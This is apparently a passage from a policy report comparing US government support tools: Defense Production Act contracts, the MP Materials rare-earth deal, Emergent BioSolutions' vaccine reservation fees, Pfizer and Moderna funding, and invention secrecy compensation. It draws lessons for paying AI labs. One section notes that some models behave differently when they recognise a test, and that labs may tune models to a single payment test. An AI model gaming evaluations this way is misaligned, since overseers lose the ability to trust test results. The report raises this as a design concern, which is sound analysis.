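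American output of primary aluminium rose from about 650,000 tonnes in 1950 to about 1.4 million tonnes in 1955. The commitments don't explain all of this growth, because the tax relief was also valuable and civilian demand was rising fast. That demand also kept the cost of the commitments low at first, since producers could sell most of their metal to ordinary customers.

When demand slumped in 1957 and 1958, the producers used their right to sell to the government, which bought far more aluminium than it needed. The stockpile later gave the government power over the industry. When the producers raised their prices in 1965, the Johnson administration threatened to sell surplus metal onto the market, and the producers withdrew the increase.

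The contracts protected the companies against a lack of buyers, and for several years this worked as the companies had hoped. In exchange, the government acquired a stockpile that it could use against them more than a decade after the contracts began, which none of the parties seems to have had in mind in 1951.

### The MP Materials deal

According to *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* (Kannan, Handler and Lange, 2025), MP Materials is the only American company that mines rare earths. Its neodymium-praseodymium oxide, or NdPr, is used in magnets for electric cars, robots and weapons. China dominates the market, and its excess capacity has pushed down prices and hurt mines elsewhere. An investor in a new American plant therefore risks a price collapse soon after the plant opens.

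The July 2025 agreement deals with this worry and several others. BamSEC's filing list, *MP Materials Corp*, shows separate contracts for the shares, the warrant, the loan, the magnet purchases and the price protection.

The Pentagon can convert its $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials into ordinary shares. It also received a warrant to buy more shares at $30.03 each, according to Adamas Intelligence's *MP Materials announces transformational partnership with the US Department of Defense*. The warrant lasts ten years.

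If the preferred stock converts at the same $30.03 as the warrant, the Pentagon would receive about 13.3 million shares for its $400 million. At MP's share price of $56.68 on 19 August 2026, these would be worth about $755 million, a paper gain of $355 million before counting the warrant. This gain overstates how well the government has done as an investor, because the share price partly reflects the government's own promises to support MP's prices and buy its magnets, which may be very expensive to keep.

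The $150 million loan is for separating heavy rare earths, which help magnets keep working at high temperatures. It runs for 12 years at a fixed rate, according to Quartr's *MP Materials (MP) Status Update summary* (2026).

The ten-year purchase commitment covers magnets for both defence and commercial use, according to *MP Materials lands multi-billion Pentagon deal*, so the Pentagon may not end up with all of them. As in the aluminium contracts, the commitment protects MP Materials from the risk of building a plant and finding no customers.

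The price floor of $110 per kilogram lasts ten years. At the time of the deal, the price in China was under $60, according to Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy. Argus Media's *US DoD to invest $400mn in rare earth producer MP* (2025) put the floor more than $40 above the Chinese benchmark, which implies a price just under $70. The two sources may have treated Chinese taxes differently. On either figure, the floor started well above the market price, so it was initially a subsidy as well as insurance.

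The payment at two market prices would be:

- At $60, the government owes $50 on each kilogram, or $50 million for every 1,000 tonnes.
- At $95, it owes $15 on each kilogram, or $15 million for every 1,000 tonnes.

If MP produced 1,000 tonnes a year and the price stayed at $60 for all ten years, the floor would cost the government $500 million, more than the Pentagon paid for its shares. At 5,000 tonnes a year it would cost $2.5 billion. The government wants MP to expand, but expansion would raise the cost of the floor. A single year at $60 and 1,000 tonnes would cost $50 million, the threshold above which section 303 normally requires a vote in Congress.

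The effect of a price floor also depends on the reference price. Analysts at Benchmark Mineral Intelligence said at the time that prices outside China had risen three- to fivefold since China restricted exports. If the floor is measured against a Chinese price, a company that sells for more elsewhere could collect both the top-up and the higher price. If it is measured against the price the company receives, the company has less reason to bargain hard with its customers.

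Kannan and colleagues list profit sharing among the main terms. With a simple floor, the government receives nothing when the price is high. If it took 30 percent of any price above $110, a market price of $130 would bring it $6 per kilogram, or $6 million for every 1,000 tonnes. That wouldn't recover much of what the government paid when the price was $60, but would make the arrangement less one-sided.

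It is hard to judge how much of what the deal supports would have happened without it. The magnet factory probably would not have been built, at least at its planned size, since few private investors would build it while China could undercut its prices. The effect of the price floor is less clear, because it covers NdPr from a mine that MP was already running. Some of the money therefore supports output that MP might have produced anyway, unless low prices had forced the mine to cut back or close.

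### Who bears the risk of a low price

The table compares the tools for a hypothetical plant that makes 1,000 tonnes of a metal a year at a full cost of $90 per kilogram, including the cost of capital. With no support, its owner loses $30 million a year if the market price is $60 per kilogram and makes $30 million if the price is $120. The figures are yearly results for the firm and the government, in millions of dollars.

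| Support | Firm at $60 | Government at $60 | Firm at $120 | Government at $120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −30 | 0 | +30 | 0 |
| Grant worth $10 million a year | −20 | −10 | +40 | −10 |
| Commitment to buy all output at $90 | 0 | −30 | 0 | +30 |
| Price floor at $90 | 0 | −30 | +30 | 0 |
| Price floor at $90, with 30 percent of gains shared | 0 | −30 | +21 | +9 |
| Government owns 15 percent of the firm | −25.5 | −4.5 | +25.5 | +4.5 |

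The grant costs the government the same at either price, which makes it easy to budget for. But the firm still bears the full drop in the market price, so a grant protects it poorly against Chinese dumping. The grant also pays the firm an extra $10 million in good years, when it needs no help.

A fixed-price purchase commitment and a price floor protect the firm equally well when the market price is $60, but at $120 only the purchase commitment lets the government buy the metal for $30 less than its market value. The commitment also leaves the government with 1,000 tonnes of metal to use, store or sell, whereas under the floor the metal goes to ordinary customers. The aluminium contracts were another variant, in which the firm could choose whether to sell to the government.

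Loans don't fit neatly in the table because the borrower bears the price risk until it can no longer repay, and then the government bears part of it. A loan guarantee works in much the same way, except that a private bank provides the money and checks the borrower first. If the government guarantees the whole loan, the bank has little reason to check carefully.

Equity moves little of the price risk, because a government with 15 percent of the shares bears only 15 percent of the loss.

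### When the government owns part of a competitor

The Pentagon's purchase of a stake in MP was a new use of the Act. Section 303 allows the president to "make provision" for several kinds of support but doesn't explicitly mention buying shares. MP told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the Pentagon had invested under section 303, and members of Congress have since asked about the legal basis.

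Ownership also gives the government an interest in one company's success while it still makes decisions that affect that company and its competitors. Officials decide which mines get permits, which suppliers win defence contracts, which imports face tariffs, and which other companies receive Title III money. They may make these decisions fairly, but a rival that loses a contract to MP now has a reason to doubt their fairness.

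The price floor makes the conflict stronger. Suppose a tariff raised the market price of NdPr by $20 a kilogram, from $60 to $80, and the floor's reference price rose with it. The government would save $20 million on every 1,000 tonnes it supported, and companies that buy NdPr would pay the extra $20 instead. The government would then have a financial reason to favour the tariff even if the tariff did little for national security. As a buyer of magnets, the government would also have some reason to oppose the tariff, and it isn't obvious which reason would be stronger.

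A government that is a company's shareholder, lender, customer and guarantor can put pressure on its managers without using its votes. MP probably depends on the government most when the market price is lowest, since at $60 nearly half of the $110 MP receives would come from the government.

Congress has begun to respond. The House bill would forbid the government from using the Act to acquire shares if that would leave it with 15 percent or more of a company, a limit very close to the MP stake. Before acquiring shares, the manager of the Fund would have to report that the company couldn't raise equity privately on reasonable terms, and the government would have to sell its shares as soon as commercially feasible. The bill would also bar Title III support for any company in which the president, the vice president, certain senior officials or their close family hold at least 20 percent of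 a class of shares. A Senate defence panel proposed its own limits in June, including an oversight board and regular briefings, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026).

These limits would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it. With a 14 percent stake, the government would still gain from a tariff that helps the company. Requiring it to sell the stake would end its interest as a shareholder, but it would still have a financial interest because it pays for the price floor.

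The bill might also make long price guarantees harder to offer. It would limit any subsidy to one year, with renewals of up to 180 days. If a price floor counts as a subsidy, this limit would defeat the floor's purpose, because investors would be unlikely to build a plant with a twenty-year life in return for a one-year guarantee. The bill would create a separate programme for critical minerals that expressly allows price floors, so its drafters seem to have wanted to keep price floors for those minerals.

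### The energy programmes of 2026

Trump used the waiver in all five of his April 2026 determinations, which declared large parts of the energy industry essential to national defence. They covered coal supply and coal-fired power, electricity grid equipment, petroleum production and refining, natural gas, and large-scale energy infrastructure.

The money came from $1 billion that Congress had set aside for the Act in July 2025, available until September 2027. Roll Call reported that the law gave no further direction on how to spend it, because of budget rules, although the White House and Republican lawmakers had fossil fuel projects in mind. By late October the administration had announced:

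- up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants
- up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in Oakland, California
- up to $50 million for power lines serving customers in Virginia and West Virginia
- $42 million for the Constitution Pipeline
- up to $150 million for refineries, fuel storage and logistics, according to Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026)

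These come to $742 million, or about three-quarters of the $1 billion if all of it came from the same source.

As announced, the awards mainly contribute to the cost of a project, so they are grants in practice. In recent decades, agencies have mostly used Title III for grants and have seldom used its loans or purchase commitments, which were central to the Act in the 1950s. The preference is understandable, because a grant has a fixed cost that fits a yearly budget, while a loan needs staff who can assess borrowers, and a purchase commitment can leave a later administration with a large stock of unneeded material, such as aluminium.

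Still, a grant only helps if the project lacks money. The Constitution Pipeline stalled amid opposition from New York officials, which $42 million does not remove. The power lines belong to Appalachian Power, a regulated utility that can normally recover such costs from its customers over time. It may well build them sooner with $40 million of federal money, but it might have built them anyway. The additionality test in section 303 is meant to make the administration consider these questions, but the waiver allowed it to skip the test.

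Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have come to use the Act as a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. The energy awards support this view, particularly since officials justified several of them by promising consumers lower bills, a reasonable aim but not a military one. CBS News found experts sceptical that the refinery money would lower fuel prices. The case against the Act is weaker for rare earths, because the military needs them and a foreign rival controls most of the supply.

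### Paying for output when the state wants delay

Under Title III, the government could pay for much of what a frontier lab uses. It could lend money for a data centre, promise to buy computing time, or guarantee a loan for new power lines. Section 301 covers support to "protect" as well as expand essential production, so the government could perhaps also finance better security for model weights. The House bill would set up a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI, but the subcommittee would study how such technology can improve efficiency and fill gaps in supply.

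Title III has no obvious way to pay a lab for holding back a dangerous model, which reduces supply, at least for a while. The finding under section 303 concerns an industrial resource, material or technology that the country lacks, and a three-month delay in release is not one of these.

Some of the tools would make delay more expensive. Suppose the government commits to pay a lab $200 million for access to a new model during the coming calendar year, in equal monthly payments that begin when the lab delivers it. If the lab spends the first three months of the year on further safety tests, it loses $50 million in addition to its commercial sales for those months. The government could reduce the problem by making the tests a condition of delivery and starting the twelve months when the model passes. Further testing would then postpone the payments without reducing them, although the lab would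 still want to pass quickly.

The MP Materials price floor comes closest to paying for restraint. It covers the neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr) that the company stockpiles as well as what it sells, so the company can keep material off the market and still receive support. But stored NdPr stays useful and can be sold later, while an AI model that a lab holds back loses value quickly as rivals overtake it. Title III contains no method for pricing that loss.

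## Vaccine makers: paid reserve capacity and the firm that declined development money

An airline in the reserve fleet flies its pledged jets for ordinary customers every day, so the military has a fair idea whether they will work. A vaccine factory that a government holds in reserve may produce almost nothing until a pandemic comes. In 2020 the United States began paying Emergent BioSolutions, a Maryland company, about $27 million a month to keep such factories ready. Roughly three-quarters of the vaccine doses its Baltimore plant then made were wasted. That summer Pfizer refused federal money to develop its vaccine, but accepted a large order that depended on regulators authorising the vaccine.

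### Emergent's business with the stockpile

Emergent began in 1998, when its founders bought a vaccine laboratory from the state of Michigan. It came to specialise in vaccines that few buyers except governments would want. In 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ordered $261 million of Emergent's anthrax vaccine for the national stockpile of emergency medicines and signed a ten-year, $2 billion contract for its smallpox vaccine, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis's *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021). Robert Kadlec, the official responsible for these awards, had earlier earned at least $360,000 consulting for the company.

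Emergent and the stockpile depend on each other, Emergent slightly more. In January 2024, after the failures in Baltimore, the military ordered up to $41.8 million more anthrax vaccine without competition because it believed only one company could supply it, according to HigherGov. When a government has only one supplier, it can cancel a contract but can't easily stop buying from the company.

The Baltimore plant, called Bayview, was part of a separate partnership that Emergent and HHS set up in 2012, which was meant to give the country spare vaccine factories for an emergency. When the emergency came, Emergent BioSolutions (2020) announced a new federal order worth about $628 million, with $542.7 million for manufacturing capacity and $85.5 million for extra lines to fill vials.

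### What the monthly fee paid for

The order ran from May 2020 to the end of 2021 and reserved space at Bayview, which would make the vaccine, and at two other Maryland sites that would package it. Emergent set the fee by estimating how many batches the plants could produce and what each was worth. The fee counted towards the cost of manufacturing if HHS used the capacity. In any month when HHS had nothing to make, the capacity lapsed and Emergent kept the money.

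Emergent's chief financial officer told investors in July 2020 that the reservation involved minimal costs, and named the fees as one of the main reasons the company's profit margins had risen. In terms of the retainer formula, the fee was far above the cost of staying ready. Although vaccine capacity was scarce in 2020, Emergent probably turned away little business by reserving it. HHS could release the reserved space for Emergent to sell to vaccine developers that officials had approved, and that July the company signed manufacturing contracts worth $482 million with Johnson & Johnson and $174 million with AstraZeneca.

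The order included one term on quality, in which HHS (2020) required Emergent to keep the reserved capacity ready for "current good manufacturing practices", the minimum standards that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets for clean and consistent production. Officials could visit the sites and had the right to inspect and accept the work. But the routine deliverables were documents: a quarterly manufacturing schedule, construction plans, and a monthly report on how much capacity was available and in use. HHS kept paying the monthly fee while the plant did badly in one inspection after another, so passing an inspection evidently wasn't a condition of payment.

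A similar contract with the Texas A&M University System also relied heavily on documents. Under HHS's *CIADM Manufacturing Capacity Reservation and Expansion* (2020), a monthly report was "acceptable" if it contained the required content, and a deliverable counted as accepted if officials didn't return it within three business days. A report could therefore be acceptable even if it described an inadequate plant. The contract did also require a final validation report on the new equipment, which comes closer to testing the plant.

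### Warnings and contamination

Officials had early warning of problems at Bayview. On 1 April 2020, almost eight weeks before the award, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the HHS office that ran the contract, found "substantial evidence" that Bayview was breaking manufacturing standards, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). FDA inspectors visited the same month and found untrained employees and poor separation between areas. In June the FDA told Emergent that the company was not ready for commercial operations.

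The government's manufacturing adviser, Carlo de Notaristefani, also visited in June. He reported that Bayview had focused on research for more than eight years, and he rated its staffing and compliance as significant risks. BARDA audited the plant again that summer and listed three "critical" problems. Even so, on 23 July HHS awarded Emergent another $30 million to reserve more space there. HHS later cut the award to $20 million. Kadlec told investigators that nobody had told him about the adverse findings before the award or during that summer.

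Emergent's managers also knew about the problems. In June 2020 Sean Kirk, the executive in charge of manufacturing, wrote to a colleague about the quality department that "room to improve is a huge understatement." The following February, on top of a regular bonus of about $320,000, the board gave Kirk a special bonus of $100,000 for expanding the business and for exceptional performance. None of the executives' 2020 evaluations mentioned the problems at Bayview.

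Microbes ruined seven AstraZeneca batches in October and November 2020, and AstraZeneca's specialists traced the problem partly to poor cleaning. In December, Emergent lost about 30 million Johnson & Johnson doses to contamination and equipment failure. In March 2021, Johnson & Johnson's tests found that a batch of its vaccine contained the virus used in AstraZeneca's.

FDA inspectors spent nine days at the plant that April, and their report, which the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published, shows how easily this could happen. Security footage showed employees dragging unsealed bags of medical waste through a corridor that held raw materials. On 19 occasions in about a month, one worker entered the production areas of both vaccines on the same day, but the worker recorded only one shower in that period. Paint was peeling from the walls and floors.

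Some employees had also tried to mislead the FDA. About an hour before inspectors toured the plant on 11 February 2021, staff took bright yellow "hold" tags off two containers of Johnson & Johnson vaccine with a possible quality problem, then replaced them that evening. A consultant who was there concluded that they wanted to avoid drawing the inspectors' attention.

The FDA asked Emergent to stop production on 16 April 2021 and let it resume that summer. Emergent and its customers destroyed about 240 million doses made before the shutdown, and another 60 million expired in quarantine. The 15 batches Emergent made after restarting, about 225 million doses, were also unusable. These losses totaled 525 million doses, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). The FDA cleared about 180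 million doses for use.

HHS began withholding payment in the spring of 2021, starting with the $18.5 million of the $27 million monthly fee that covered two manufacturing areas. It ended the contract on 1 November, having paid $330 million, and avoided paying another $320 million. To avoid a long legal fight, HHS agreed with Emergent to end the contract "for convenience" instead of declaring the company in default. It did not ask for any money back, because some of the doses had been usable.

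Democratic majority staff wrote the congressional reports, and they had some interest in blaming the Trump administration for the award and crediting the Biden administration with ending it. But the reports rely mostly on Emergent's emails and on inspections, and European, Canadian and South African regulators reached similar conclusions about the plant in early 2022.

### The retainer or the oversight

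Another possible explanation is that officials failed to supervise a bad plant, and that the retainer had little to do with it. Peter Marks, who headed the FDA's vaccine centre, more or less accepted this, telling investigators "shame on us" for assuming that an experienced company would make the vaccines well. HHS's contract already required good manufacturing practice, and HHS was able to withhold the fee when it finally decided to.

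The private contracts also support the view that the contamination happened because Emergent's staff didn't know how to keep two viruses apart, and not because of how the company was paid. Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay Emergent by the batch, $2.5 million each in the first year and $3.5 million in the second, and AstraZeneca's contract was also for a set number of batches. Neither arrangement produced a clean plant, and AstraZeneca paid more than $21 million for 18 batches that failed. The batches Emergent made after HHS stopped paying most of the fee were, if anything, worse, since none of them was usable.

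Still, the way HHS paid affected how much the failure cost and how long officials could ignore it. The FDA found the plant non-compliant in April 2020, September 2020 and February 2021. If the contract had, from the start, made the $18.5 million a month that HHS later withheld depend on passing an FDA inspection, Emergent would have gone without about $185 million over the ten months from June 2020 to March 2021. With that much money at risk, the board might have hired experienced staff sooner, or taken on one vaccine instead of two. HHS would also not have needed an official brave enough to stop payments during a pandemic.

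If HHS had insisted on a passed inspection before paying anything, Emergent might have refused, and HHS had few other plants to turn to. Such a clause would also have given employees more reason to hide the tags, because $18.5 million a month would have depended on the visit, and they hid them even when no monthly fee did. The evidence suggests that inexperience and weak supervision caused the contamination. The retainer was flawed because it gave Emergent no financial reason to fix the plant, which left officials who were in a hurry to make sure it did.

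### Pfizer's order and Moderna's funding

In July 2020 the government agreed to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech for $1.95 billion, or $19.50 a dose. It would pay only if the vaccine was successfully manufactured and approved, and it had the right to buy another 500 million doses, according to AHA's *Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine candidate tapped by HHS for large-scale production*. Fortune (2020) noted that Pfizer, unlike Moderna, had received no government money for testing its vaccine.

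Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said in September 2020 that the company would absorb the loss in that case. In CBS News' *Pfizer CEO says company will know if vaccine works*, he explained why Pfizer had refused development money: "I wanted to liberate our scientists from any bureaucracy." He said government money comes with conditions because the people who provide it want reports and want to know the company's next move. In CSIS's *Book Event*, a later conversation at a Washington think tank, he added that taxpayers' money should come with conditions, but that committees would have discussed every detail of Pfizer's plans while the virus spread. He had also hoped to keep Pfizer out of an election-year argument over how soon a vaccine should appear, but admitted that this hadn't really worked.

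In the same conversation, Bourla praised the FDA and said he preferred a regulator with very high standards that everyone has to follow, so he was not asking for less regulation. Pfizer avoided supervision of how it did the work, but the FDA still judged the result and the government still paid for it.

Few companies could have accepted those terms. Bourla said that Pfizer expected to spend more than $2 billion before knowing whether it had a vaccine. A firm that spends $2 billion and thinks it has an even chance of approval needs a profit of $4 billion on success to break even, and the first order was worth less than half that. Pfizer could take the risk because it had income from other drugs and could expect further sales. The government's option alone would have been worth $9.75 billion at the same price per dose. BioNTech, a much smaller company, accepted a German government grant of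 up to €375 million.

Moderna had never brought a product to market, and the American government carried most of its risk. BARDA supported the development of its vaccine with $955 million and reimbursed all allowable costs, according to Moderna. The government also promised up to $1.525 billion for the first 100 million doses. FDAnews' *Moderna Lands $1.5 Billion Vaccine Contract From Operation Warp Speed* put the payment for making and delivering them at $1.2 billion, with another $300 million if the FDA authorised or licensed the vaccine. MLO's *HHS, DOD contract with Moderna for vaccine candidate* (2020) reported that Moderna would make the doses during the trials and that the government would own them.

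The table shows roughly what the government stood to pay under each arrangement. The Moderna figure for a failed vaccine is a maximum, because officials would probably have stopped the programme early if the trials had gone badly.

| Arrangement | If the FDA approves no vaccine | If it does |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent's reservation fee | $542 million | $542 million |
| Pfizer's first order | nothing | $1.95 billion |
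| Moderna's development money and first order | up to about $2.2 billion | about $2.5 billion |

Including development money, the government paid almost $25 per dose for the first 100 million Moderna doses, about $5 more than it paid for Pfizer's. This overstates the difference, because the same research also served later orders.

The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. That short lead is weak evidence for Bourla's belief that freedom from government committees played a key role in Pfizer's speed, because Pfizer was a far larger company and Moderna kept almost the same pace while filing its reports. It is safer to conclude that either method of funding can produce a good vaccine if the company is competent and cannot sell the product until a regulator has examined it. The $300 million bonus was probably a minor incentive for Moderna, which needed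 the authorisation anyway to sell anything.

### Paying on approval when the product is an AI model

Pfizer's terms worked because people outside the company could judge whether the vaccine was good enough. The FDA had announced in June 2020 that it expected a vaccine to prevent at least 50 percent of cases. Pfizer planned to enrol 44,000 people in its main trial, so the difference between the vaccine and placebo groups would be hard to mistake or fake. Regulators in Europe, Japan, Israel and Canada also reviewed and approved the vaccine. Their agreement mattered because the FDA is part of HHS, which was also a buyer.

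Some commitments by AI labs would suit this kind of contract. If a lab promises to keep computing power in reserve, officials can call for it without warning and see whether a large job starts on time. HHS never tested Bayview this way, and by Emergent's own account the plant first ran at full capacity when it was already making vaccines for the public. If a lab promises to protect its model weights, the government can hire specialists to try to steal them, and pay the lab if the specialists fail. That result would not stay valid for as long as the result of a vaccine trial, since new software or a new employee could create a vulnerability the following week, so the specialists would have to keep trying.

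A contract that pays for a "safe" model would be much harder to write. Testers can show that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, but if they find no such help, they may have asked the wrong questions. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Developers also keep changing what a model can do after its release, for example by connecting it to new tools, whereas the vaccine stays as it was when the FDA approved it. And there is no figure like the 50 percent threshold for vaccines that testers in several countries would accept as showing that a model is fit to release.

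A government could still pay for narrower results, such as a model's refusal rate on a secret set of dangerous requests, as long as the lab does not help choose the requests or the testers. But the more a payment depends on one test, the more a lab gains by preparing its model for that test and neglecting unmeasured dangers. Pfizer had no such shortcut, because its trial could succeed only if the vaccine prevented disease.

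Like a purchase commitment under Title III, Pfizer's terms would make delay expensive for a lab. A lab that found a serious danger in its own model and withheld the model would receive nothing, so it would have a financial reason to persuade itself and the testers that the danger was small.

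## Secrecy orders: compensation for being kept from selling or publishing

When the US government forbids an inventor to publish or sell an invention, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the inventor claim compensation for the damage. This is the closest legal precedent for paying an AI lab to withhold a model. Private inventors have rarely collected anything under the Act, mainly because they could not prove what they would have sold.

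### Who imposes an order, and how long it lasts

Staff at the Patent and Trademark Office screen every patent application for security risks. They compare it with a classified list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to a defence agency. The most recent publicly available version of the list dates from 1971 and includes inflatable rafts and solar generators as well as chemical weapons, according to Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*.

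If the head of the agency believes that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order. The inventor then can't get a patent, and can go to prison for up to two years for telling anyone new about the invention without permission. According to USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), one type of order mainly prevents unlawful exports and otherwise allows wide use of the information, while another treats the information like any classified material. An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it any number of times. The inventor can petition to have it loosened or lifted, and the Patent Office forwards the petition to a defence agency to decide.

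At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The Patent Office issued 356 new ones that year, nearly three times as many as the year before. The video *Your patent sucks* gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025.

Most secrecy orders cover inventions that the government paid for, so the inventor often has a government customer already. Private inventors bear most of the commercial loss. Officials call the orders on their inventions "John Doe" orders, and these made up 76 of the 674 new orders from fiscal 2020 to 2024.

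The Act applies only to inventions in patent applications. AI labs usually protect a model by keeping its weights secret rather than patenting it, so a secrecy order could not normally stop a release, and the lab would have no claim under the Act. Past claims under the Act are useful here because they show how officials and judges have set compensation for inventors kept from selling or publishing their work.

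### The right to compensation

Under a 1917 law, an inventor could claim compensation only if the government used the invention. The 1951 Act added compensation for damage that the secrecy order itself causes. In *Halpern v. United States*, a 1958 appeal, Judge Waterman explained that Congress wanted to protect inventors and to encourage inventions with military uses.

Section 183 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code gives inventors two ways to seek compensation for a secrecy order. They can apply to the agency that asked for the order as soon as the Patent Office says it would otherwise grant the patent. If they can't agree on an amount, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Or the inventor can wait until the government lifts the order and the patent issues, then sue without first applying to the agency.

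Either way, an inventor may wait years before making a claim. James Constant, an engineer whose case is discussed below, complained in 1970 that "the early exploitation of technical advantage is what counts". Early exploitation matters even more for an AI model, because its lead over rivals is short.

The agency that sought the secrecy order is also the first to decide an inventor's claim for compensation. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, a 1980 report by the House Committee on Government Operations, found that agencies had little or no incentive to settle these claims. It also noted that defence agencies saw no damage when the government was the only possible buyer for an invention and didn't buy it.

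### One claim, from the Army to the court

James Linick, a semi-retired engineer, designed ways to steer artillery shells in flight. He applied for a patent in February 2002, and that August the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the Army's recommendation. In December 2007 the office told Linick that his invention qualified for a patent, but that it would withhold the patent because of the order. The notice allowed him to claim compensation, and he asked the Army for it in March 2008.

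The Army took almost three years to give a substantive answer. By then Linick was in poor health and had recorded his testimony in case he died before a trial. He sued for $2.5 million in September 2010. The Army finally rejected his claim in March 2011, and the Court of Federal Claims held a three-day trial that October. Judge Wheeler ruled for the government in 2012, about ten years after the secrecy order was issued and while it was still in force.

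Linick had better evidence than most inventors because he had sold two related patents to Bofors, a Swedish arms maker, for $2 million in 1995. He argued that he would probably have found a buyer for his newer, more advanced designs too.

Wheeler tested this by looking at the years between 1997 and the order, when Linick was free to show his designs to anyone. The Army had turned them down, partly because one design would have thrown pieces of heavy metal over the heads of friendly troops. American and German arms companies had shown no lasting interest. After the order, Linick approached several foreign governments without success, but he had no letter or witness from any of them to show that secrecy was the reason. By his own account, a meeting in India ended when he asked about the country's GPS technology.

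Wheeler also pointed out that Linick had never asked for permission to show the secret application to a buyer. Linick's side replied that he had no serious buyer to request permission for. The judge thought this position was inconsistent, which seems a little harsh, since a buyer is unlikely to become serious about an invention it can't examine. Still, Linick probably would have lost even under a more generous rule, because buyers who could examine his ideas before the order hadn't wanted them.

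### Why claims for lost profits failed

Wheeler relied on a line of earlier cases, of which Constant's is the most detailed. Constant had invented a radar system that could read coded labels on railway wagons, buses and shipping containers. An order kept it secret from May 1970 to August 1971. In 1980 Judge Davis held that Constant could claim even though the order had not delayed his patent, as long as he proved that it had caused him a loss.

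Constant was the only witness at the trial. He asked for $165,523 in lost profits, most of it from studies he had offered to carry out for companies and government agencies. In *Constant v. United States*, Judge Seto rejected the whole sum as conjecture. Several companies had answered Constant's letters, but none had offered a contract. He had no working prototype until after the secrecy order ended, and two banks had refused him loans without mentioning the order. He also could not recover the cost of getting the order lifted, which he put at $4,000 of his own time and $705 in legal fees.

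Two pieces of evidence in the case came close to showing what would have happened without the order. Constant had a permit to show the invention to federal agencies throughout, and they also turned it down. The railways' trade association did return a proposal because of the order, which gave Constant documentary evidence of the kind Linick later lacked. But the railways had already chosen a rival system, and in a July 1971 sample, 92 percent of freight cars carried its labels. Seto concluded that the railways would not have bought Constant's system even without the order.

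In *Lear Siegler* (1980), the court held that a secrecy order does not by itself entitle the owner to compensation, and that the owner must prove both an injury and its amount. The claimant in *Weiss v. United States* (2001) tried to use the royalties that courts award in other patent disputes to calculate lost profits. The judge found no actual or potential customers and wrote that Weiss had evidence of "a bright idea" but not of a valuable one.

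Judges have good reason to require strict proof of losses. In 2007 an inventor sought $500 million for the loss he believed a secrecy order would have caused, although the government had refused to impose one. If courts accepted inventors' own forecasts, every order could become very expensive. But requiring strict proof makes the inventor bear all the uncertainty, even though the government's order is one reason the evidence is missing.

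Courts can hear these cases behind closed doors, but Nestor explains that the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to exclude evidence or even end a case. It recently defeated a patent and copyright suit over identification software this way, according to Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege*.

### What the government has paid

Few inventors claim compensation. The Committee counted 29 claims to the Defense Department between 1945 and 1980, about one for every thousand orders that the military's patent board had requested. The department had denied ten and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued. Most of the others were still pending.

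The table shows how five claims ended.

| Claimant | Main basis of the claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Telephone and Telegraph | Government use of a radar invention | $1 million in 1961, plus up to $2.9 million in licence fees over 12 years |
| General Electric | Government use of a radar invention | $1.275 million in 1977, including a licence for future use |
| Constant | Lost profits and expenses | Nothing |
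| Linick | Lost sales | Nothing |
| Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic | Damage from the order | $63,000 in 2015 |

The Damnjanovics had invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. They also argued that the order violated their freedom of speech, but the Air Force had already lifted it, and the court ruled that they could no longer challenge it on that ground. Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret* called their settlement a rare case of the government paying private inventors for a secret application. The sum is small enough that the Air Force may have settled only to avoid the cost of a trial.

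The large payments went to big companies whose inventions the government had used. Dignan reported in *Patents* that Farrand Optical, which made gun sights, won a judgment of more than $650,000 for sights that another manufacturer had built for the Air Force from Farrand's designs. An appeals panel reversed the judgment in 1962 because Farrand had sued in the wrong court, but the full appeals court later split evenly, which let the company's choice of court stand.

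Compensation is much easier to calculate when the government has used an invention than when it has only kept the owner from selling or publishing it. The government knows how many gun sights it bought, and both sides can look up what similar licences cost. Army lawyers told the Committee that damages for secrecy itself were often a small part of a settlement. An AI lab would therefore have a much easier claim if an agency used its model while keeping it from everyone else than if the model sat unused.

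### Awards for nuclear inventions

Congress treated nuclear inventions differently. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred private patents on inventions useful only for producing fissile material or making atomic weapons, and a 1954 law narrowed the bar to weapons. Inventors had to report such inventions to the government but could apply to the Atomic Energy Commission for an award. A Patent Compensation Board advised on the amount.

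These inventors didn't have to prove lost sales, a test that would have made no sense for a part of an atomic bomb. The 1954 law required the Commission to consider how useful, novel and important the invention was, and how much of the research public money had paid for. The Commission could also consider what the owner had spent on developing it. In 1953 the government paid $300,000 for a method of slowing neutrons that Enrico Fermi and his colleagues had patented before the war. In 1955 Glenn Seaborg and three other scientists received $400,000 for their work on plutonium.

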